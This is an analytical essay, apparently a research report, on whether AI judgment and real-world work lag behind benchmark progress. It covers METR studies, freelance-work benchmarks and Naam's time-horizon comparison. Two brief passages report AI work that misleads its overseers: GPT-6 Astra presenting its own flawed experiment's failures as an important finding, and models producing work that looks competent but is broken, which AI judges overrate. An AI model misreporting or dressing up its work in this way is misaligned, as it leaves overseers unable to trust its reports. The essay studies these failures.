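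Speeding up only some steps makes the others more important. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code and running experiments and 40 spent choosing, designing and judging. If agents cut the 60 days to 6, the project takes 46 days and is 2.2 times as fast. Cutting the 6 days to 1 only reduces the total to 41, and almost all further time savings have to come from the other 40 days. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of its researchers' effort.

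If AI speeds up thinking of ideas more than testing them, the backlog of untested ideas grows, but this doesn't mean research has slowed. If a laboratory's researchers think of 10 testable ideas a month and test 8, their backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI helps them think of 20 and test 12, the backlog grows by 8 a month, even though they are testing 50% more ideas than before. Choosing which ideas to test then matters more.

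Such a laboratory could be held back by poor judgment, but also by the need for equipment, materials and time in many experiments, which would limit even a scientist with perfect judgment.

### Is judgment only behind, or also improving more slowly?

AI's judgment could lag behind its coding in level, in rate of improvement, or in both. If it lags only in level, it follows the same path as coding after a fixed delay, like Task B in the first section. If it also improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing. Suppose AI's judgment today matches the standard its coding reached a year ago. If both improve at the same rate, judgment will still be a year behind in twelve months. If judgment improves half as fast, it will be 18 months behind.

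To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to measure the delay at least twice. The two clearest series are short, and only one of them is mainly about judgment:

| What was measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations designed by AI (METR) | one year | "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" |
| Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finished alone (OpenAI) | March to November 2026 | 23% to 46% |

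METR's time horizons for checkable software tasks, by contrast, cover models released over more than seven years.

OpenAI's series is the easiest to convert into a rate, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. On the kind of curve METR uses, going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length takes about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon. Over eight months, that is one doubling about every four and a half months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months for checkable tasks. With Ord's constant failure rate, the same change takes only 0.9 doublings, or one every nine months, which would be much slower. The slower rate would fit the figures Naam reports for real tasks at OpenAI.

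METR's ratings can't show how fast models are improving, because they place models below or above a bar, and going from clearly below to borderline above might take a small improvement or an enormous one. Lewis's objection that measures of AI lack a fixed unit applies even more strongly to such ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests a way to get a better unit. The experiment randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which made it 1.8 times as fast.

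This was a pilot on one task, and a computer could check the result by timing the script. But researchers could use the same design for a judgment task if experts graded the results without knowing which model had helped. If people with the newer model wrote equally good research proposals in 7 hours instead of 8, the speed-up would be only 1.14-fold. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether progress on judgment tasks was falling further behind progress on tasks with checkable answers.

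METR found weaknesses in several kinds of judgment task, so for now there is fairly good evidence that AI is worse at judgment than at problems with checkable answers. It is unknown whether its judgment is also improving more slowly.

### Will judgment follow from general ability?

The main reason to expect judgment to keep up is that models have improved at it even though it is hard to train for. Developers are unlikely to have done much reinforcement learning on designing evaluations for METR, yet the designs got better within a year. On this view, judgment is mostly knowledge and reasoning applied to a question without a quick answer, so a model that understands experiments, statistics and earlier work more deeply should also notice more flaws in a plan.

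Evidence from Anthropic supports a weaker version of this. According to Mowshowitz, METR studied the roughly twofold speed-up there and saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. We would not expect that result if human judgment were already holding research back severely.

But people still supplied the judgment during this speed-up. In the simple model of a 100-day project, doubling the speed implies only that the steps AI hasn't accelerated take at most 50 days. They could take 40 days, as in the example above, and research would still go more than twice as fast.

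Compute can also make up for poor judgment when experiments need little of it. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an agent's. The agent then needs an average of 20 experiments per success, compared with the expert's 5. If an experiment takes an hour on a few chips, a company can run all 20 and keep what works, but it may not have enough compute to run four times as many experiments when each one requires a large training run. In that case, weak judgment makes research harder per unit of compute, even if the agent does every other step perfectly.

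How much this matters depends on whether compute for experiments becomes scarce. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra research labor, without a compute bottleneck, rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. A bottleneck could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Much progress may also depend on algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale. If so, small experiments can't replace judgment about which ideas will still work at that scale.

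Running many attempts also requires a way to recognize the good ones, which proof checkers provide in mathematics. Lewis notes that any success rate above zero would be transformative for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs. But if an agent proposes 100 research directions and one is excellent, testing them all at three months each would take one person 25 years.

### How much slow feedback would a model need?

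The opposing argument is that research judgment comes from seeing how decisions turn out. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. A developer can reward a model for proposals that experts like, but the model may then learn what sounds promising to them rather than what works.

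Cotra's 2020 formula gives a rough idea of how much compute learning from slow feedback could take. If each of the 65 billion trials in Cotra's video-game example took six months to judge, training the model would take about 10^29 FLOP, or 200 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If only one trial in a thousand took six months and the rest took a second, it would take about 10^26 FLOP, which developers can already supply.

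However, they could not supply the trials. Even one in a thousand would mean 65 million six-month research projects. More training compute wouldn't fix a shortage of finished projects, so judgment would resemble Task D, the hypothetical task that compute alone can't improve. Cotra suggested, more hopefully, that after practice on other tasks, a model might need only about 10,000 long real-world examples. At six months each, those would take 5,000 years of work, but a large research community could produce them within a few years by running many projects at once.

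People can learn judgment from far fewer than 65 million outcomes. A researcher who finishes two projects a year for 20 years completes 40, and some researchers become very good at choosing projects. They also learn from papers, colleagues and thousands of small experiments. Models already have the papers and can run the small experiments, but they may lack the brain's ability to learn so much from so few examples, which is the advantage Erdil thinks the brain still has.

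Developers could test how much training on quick feedback improves a model's judgment about long projects. A company that runs thousands of small experiments a week could train a model to predict their results, which arrive within hours. It could then ask the model which of its longer projects will succeed, and compare the model's accuracy with that of experienced researchers when the projects end. If the training improved the long-range predictions, developers could use compute to improve judgment without waiting for millions of projects to finish.

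## Are benchmarks chosen because they are tractable, and do they overstate progress?

Good research judgment is as hard to test as it is to train, so most benchmarks leave it out. They consist mainly of tasks that a program can score, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. Much of the evidence for the steady-progress view may therefore come from tasks where AI was likely to improve fastest anyway.

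### How does a task get onto a benchmark?

If a researcher built a test for AI agents by narrowing down a list of everything people do at work, the tasks left would mostly be ones that AI is about to learn. The test has to be cheap enough to run on every new model, which rules out projects that take months or need a laboratory. A program has to score the results, so the researcher also drops work whose quality experts disagree about. Each task must be self-contained, which excludes anything that depends on colleagues, customers or a company's history. Finally, the researcher removes tasks that leading models already do well and those on which they all score zero, because neither kind helps to rank the models.

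Once a benchmark is released, developers train towards it, since good scores help sell models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compare this to teaching a high school student specifically for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose all work consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, and a benchmark includes 20 of them:

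| Kind of task | Tasks | Success in year 1 | Success in year 2 | Tasks on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to score, mostly solved | 10 | 95% | 98% | 0 |
| Easy to score, within reach | 20 | 30% | 75% | 18 |
| Easy to score, out of reach | 20 | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Hard to score | 50 | 20% | 32% | 2 |

The benchmark average rises by 42 points, from 29% to 71%, while the average over all work rises by only 16, from 26% to 42%. If training for the benchmark then adds another 10 points on each of its tasks, the average over all work rises by only 2 more. Every score in the example is accurate, but treating the 20 benchmark tasks as typical of all 100 exaggerates progress.

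Real benchmarks go through a similar cycle. Lee describes the history of MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting scores, probably because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can honestly score much above 93%. By then MMLU's lead author had helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. Each benchmark therefore mainly covers the years when models learned its tasks.

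### Would people accept the code?

The most direct way to check whether automatic scoring overstates AI's abilities is to have people judge the same work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of attempts.

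METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, and none was good enough for the project to use without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task.

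The tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard, since a 38% success rate at 1.3 hours fits the one-hour time horizon METR had measured for the same model. The way METR scored the work therefore probably explains most of the difference. But four changes are a small sample. If reviewers accepted half of all changes that passed the tests, they would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time. Both projects also have strict standards, and METR used a fairly basic agent.

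METR (2026) ran a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, which for years was the best-known test of AI coding. The benchmark contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and models have to supply a valid fix for each (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the issues. Nearly all of these fixes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

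The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Across the five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score.

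The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many fixes that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. A model can therefore get closer to producing acceptable work before its acceptance rate rises. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a fix after the maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

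### Paid freelance work

Code is still easier to judge than most work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark of the same name, made up of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

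When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. The latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In July, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5, after US export controls interrupted the test at 218 projects. The best models of late 2026 came out after these tests.

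A sixfold rise in well under a year is fast, though part of it comes from a better setup. The newer models ran in stronger agent software for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized each result until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, so a full run could cost up to $36,000, not including pay for the human judges. These costs help explain why most benchmarks use a program to judge results instead.

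The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It set the agent's standard so that earlier models got about the same overall score as they had from people. On newer models the two disagreed badly:

| Models | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
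| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but made their progress look much too fast. In log-odds, the improvement it found between the earlier models and Opus 4.8 was about twice what people found. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a bathroom design with an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using such programs. Newer models can therefore get better at making their work look competent faster than AI judges get better at checking it.

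Success on the index doesn't fall as projects take humans longer, so nobody can sensibly convert these results into a time horizon. Agents still can't do some short jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Even this index leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two other tests of paid work in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

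### Can AI do Epoch AI's own work?

Epoch AI has tried to test something closer to a whole job by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it tested six models in October 2026 on 11 tasks, including planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. Hong and colleagues scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

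Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples to imitate, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

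Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model can evidently lead a broad average of benchmarks and still not be good enough to replace an employee at these tasks.

As with the 20-step problem described earlier, progress looks very different to an employer who accepts only complete work. A model that meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. If it meets each requirement 90% of the time, it meets all ten in about 35% of attempts.

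### Naam's comparison

In November 2026 Naam estimated that, at 80% success, the time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure for work inside Google. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, and the Google data from the document it published with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam took a model's ECI score, converted it into the horizon that METR's tasks would be expected to show, and divided by the horizon the company reported for the same model's real work. A rough calculation with figures given earlier comes out close to the Google ratio. The highest ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year and METR's horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.2 ECI points. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Mantell and Stewart give Gemini 4 Argon's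 ECI as 166, which is 16 points more, or 3.8 doublings:

25 minutes × 2^3.8 = about 350 minutes

Google's internal horizon is about 9 minutes, so the ratio is about 39. Nine minutes is shorter than the horizon METR measured on its own tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These use an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, whichever company made it. That estimate is probably too high. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the 50% horizon at about a working week, and 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, which would make the 80% horizon about 8 hours. The smaller ratios are more reliable because they compare each model with itself.

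Naam's article has an addendum on the objections that the ECI may not be the right index, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index is unlikely to explain the gap. To account for a ratio of 33, the ECI would have to overrate a model by five doublings, or about 21 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's figures give a similar ratio without the ECI, since 8 hours is 40 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

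Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, explaining that the company has not published any of comparable quality, and calls its redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible. Agents at Anthropic may therefore do better at real work than those at OpenAI or Google. This wouldn't change the ratios of 33 and 41, which concern the other two companies' own models. In October, Anthropic's public models weren't far ahead on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Gemini 4 Argon, and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra.

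Impossible tasks could matter much more. A researcher may ask an agent to find the cause of a problem that doesn't exist, or to use data that nobody kept. Since no agent can do such tasks, it has to succeed more often on the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's kind of curve, with the steepness used earlier, even a modest share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon:

| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the others | The 80% horizon becomes |
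|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | unchanged |
| 10% | 89% | about half as long |
| 15% | 94% | a fifth as long |
| 19% | 99% | about a 32nd as long |
| 20% | 100% | zero |

If 19% of OpenAI's internal tasks were impossible, that alone could explain nearly all of the 33-fold ratio.

The 50% horizon is a better test, because impossible tasks affect it much less. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. A working week is about 17 times that. If 19% of the tasks were impossible, removing them would still leave a tenfold gap. So the objection makes Naam's exact ratios doubtful but doesn't remove the difference between benchmarks and real work.

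### When benchmarks make AI look worse

Many benchmarks make AI look worse than it is, because their makers want to challenge the best models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests AI on work in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. It covers the fields where its makers expect AI to be most valuable and leaves out others, such as government and insurance. The score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12% of the work people do in those fields.

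Choosing questions that models get wrong can also overstate progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the test makers keep only the 50 or so it gets wrong. Its score on the finished test is zero. If it tried again, it would get about half of them right. A new model that was no better would also get about half right, and would appear to have improved by about 50 percentage points.

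Faulty questions and tests can also lower scores. OpenAI points out that coding benchmarks often use tests written to check one particular change, and these can reject a correct solution that works differently. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed. In October it reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, called three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. But overly strict tests don't seem to explain the maintainers' verdicts. METR looked at fixes that had failed the SWE-bench tests for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix.

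Real-work tests can hide progress as well. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do. But if testers keep removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay low indefinitely. Cotra argued in the exchange with Narayanan that open issues on GitHub would mislead in a similar way.

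Code that people accepted also provides evidence of progress. Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted changes would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. People directed the AI and could choose suitable tasks, so this doesn't measure what agents can do alone. The time estimates could also be wrong. But the changes had to be good enough for OpenAI to use, which an automatic score doesn't require.

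### Is the gap constant or growing?

For the question of compute, it matters less how far real work is behind than whether it is falling further behind. A gap in percentage points can't easily show this. Suppose success on a benchmark and on real work follow the same S-curve, but real work is always exactly one year late:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
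| Benchmark | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Real work | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Gap in points | 6 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 15 |

The gap grows about fourfold and then shrinks, even though the delay stays constant. A constant delay could therefore explain why, in METR's study of SWE-bench fixes, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The result is also statistically weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if METR includes only models that were the best when they came out. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automatic score.

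Time horizons are easier to interpret, because the ratio of benchmark to real-work horizons stays the same if both double equally often. With a ratio of 33, real-work horizons would then stay about 18 months behind at the November rate. But if real-work horizons double only every seven months and benchmark horizons every 3.6, the ratio triples each year, reaching about 100 after one year and 300 after two.

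Naam thinks the gap is widening, mainly because of the four months of OpenAI data mentioned earlier, but there are other reasons to suspect it. Epoch AI found its recent acceleration only on measures that focus on programming and mathematics. If AI progress on other work has continued at its old pace, the gap must have grown since reasoning models arrived. The AI judge's scores on the freelance projects also showed that automatic scores can rise faster than quality as judged by people.

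However, METR found similar exponential trends in several domains with very different time horizons, and human judges, who are harder to fool than the AI judge, still saw the automation rate of freelance work rise sixfold. METR also thought in 2025 that agents might be improving as fast at documentation and code quality as at getting programs to work, though from a lower starting point. The evidence therefore establishes that the gap is large, but not that it is widening, though that is plausible.

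If the ratio stays at 33, the earlier estimates of how horizons lengthen with training compute imply that, with unchanged methods, real work would need roughly 300 to 5,000 times as much training compute as a benchmark task of the same length. That is a high threshold, as for the hypothetical Task B, and better methods can lower it. If the ratio keeps growing as compute increases, real work also gains less than benchmark tasks from each tenfold increase, as Task C does, and no fixed multiple of compute would be enough to catch up.
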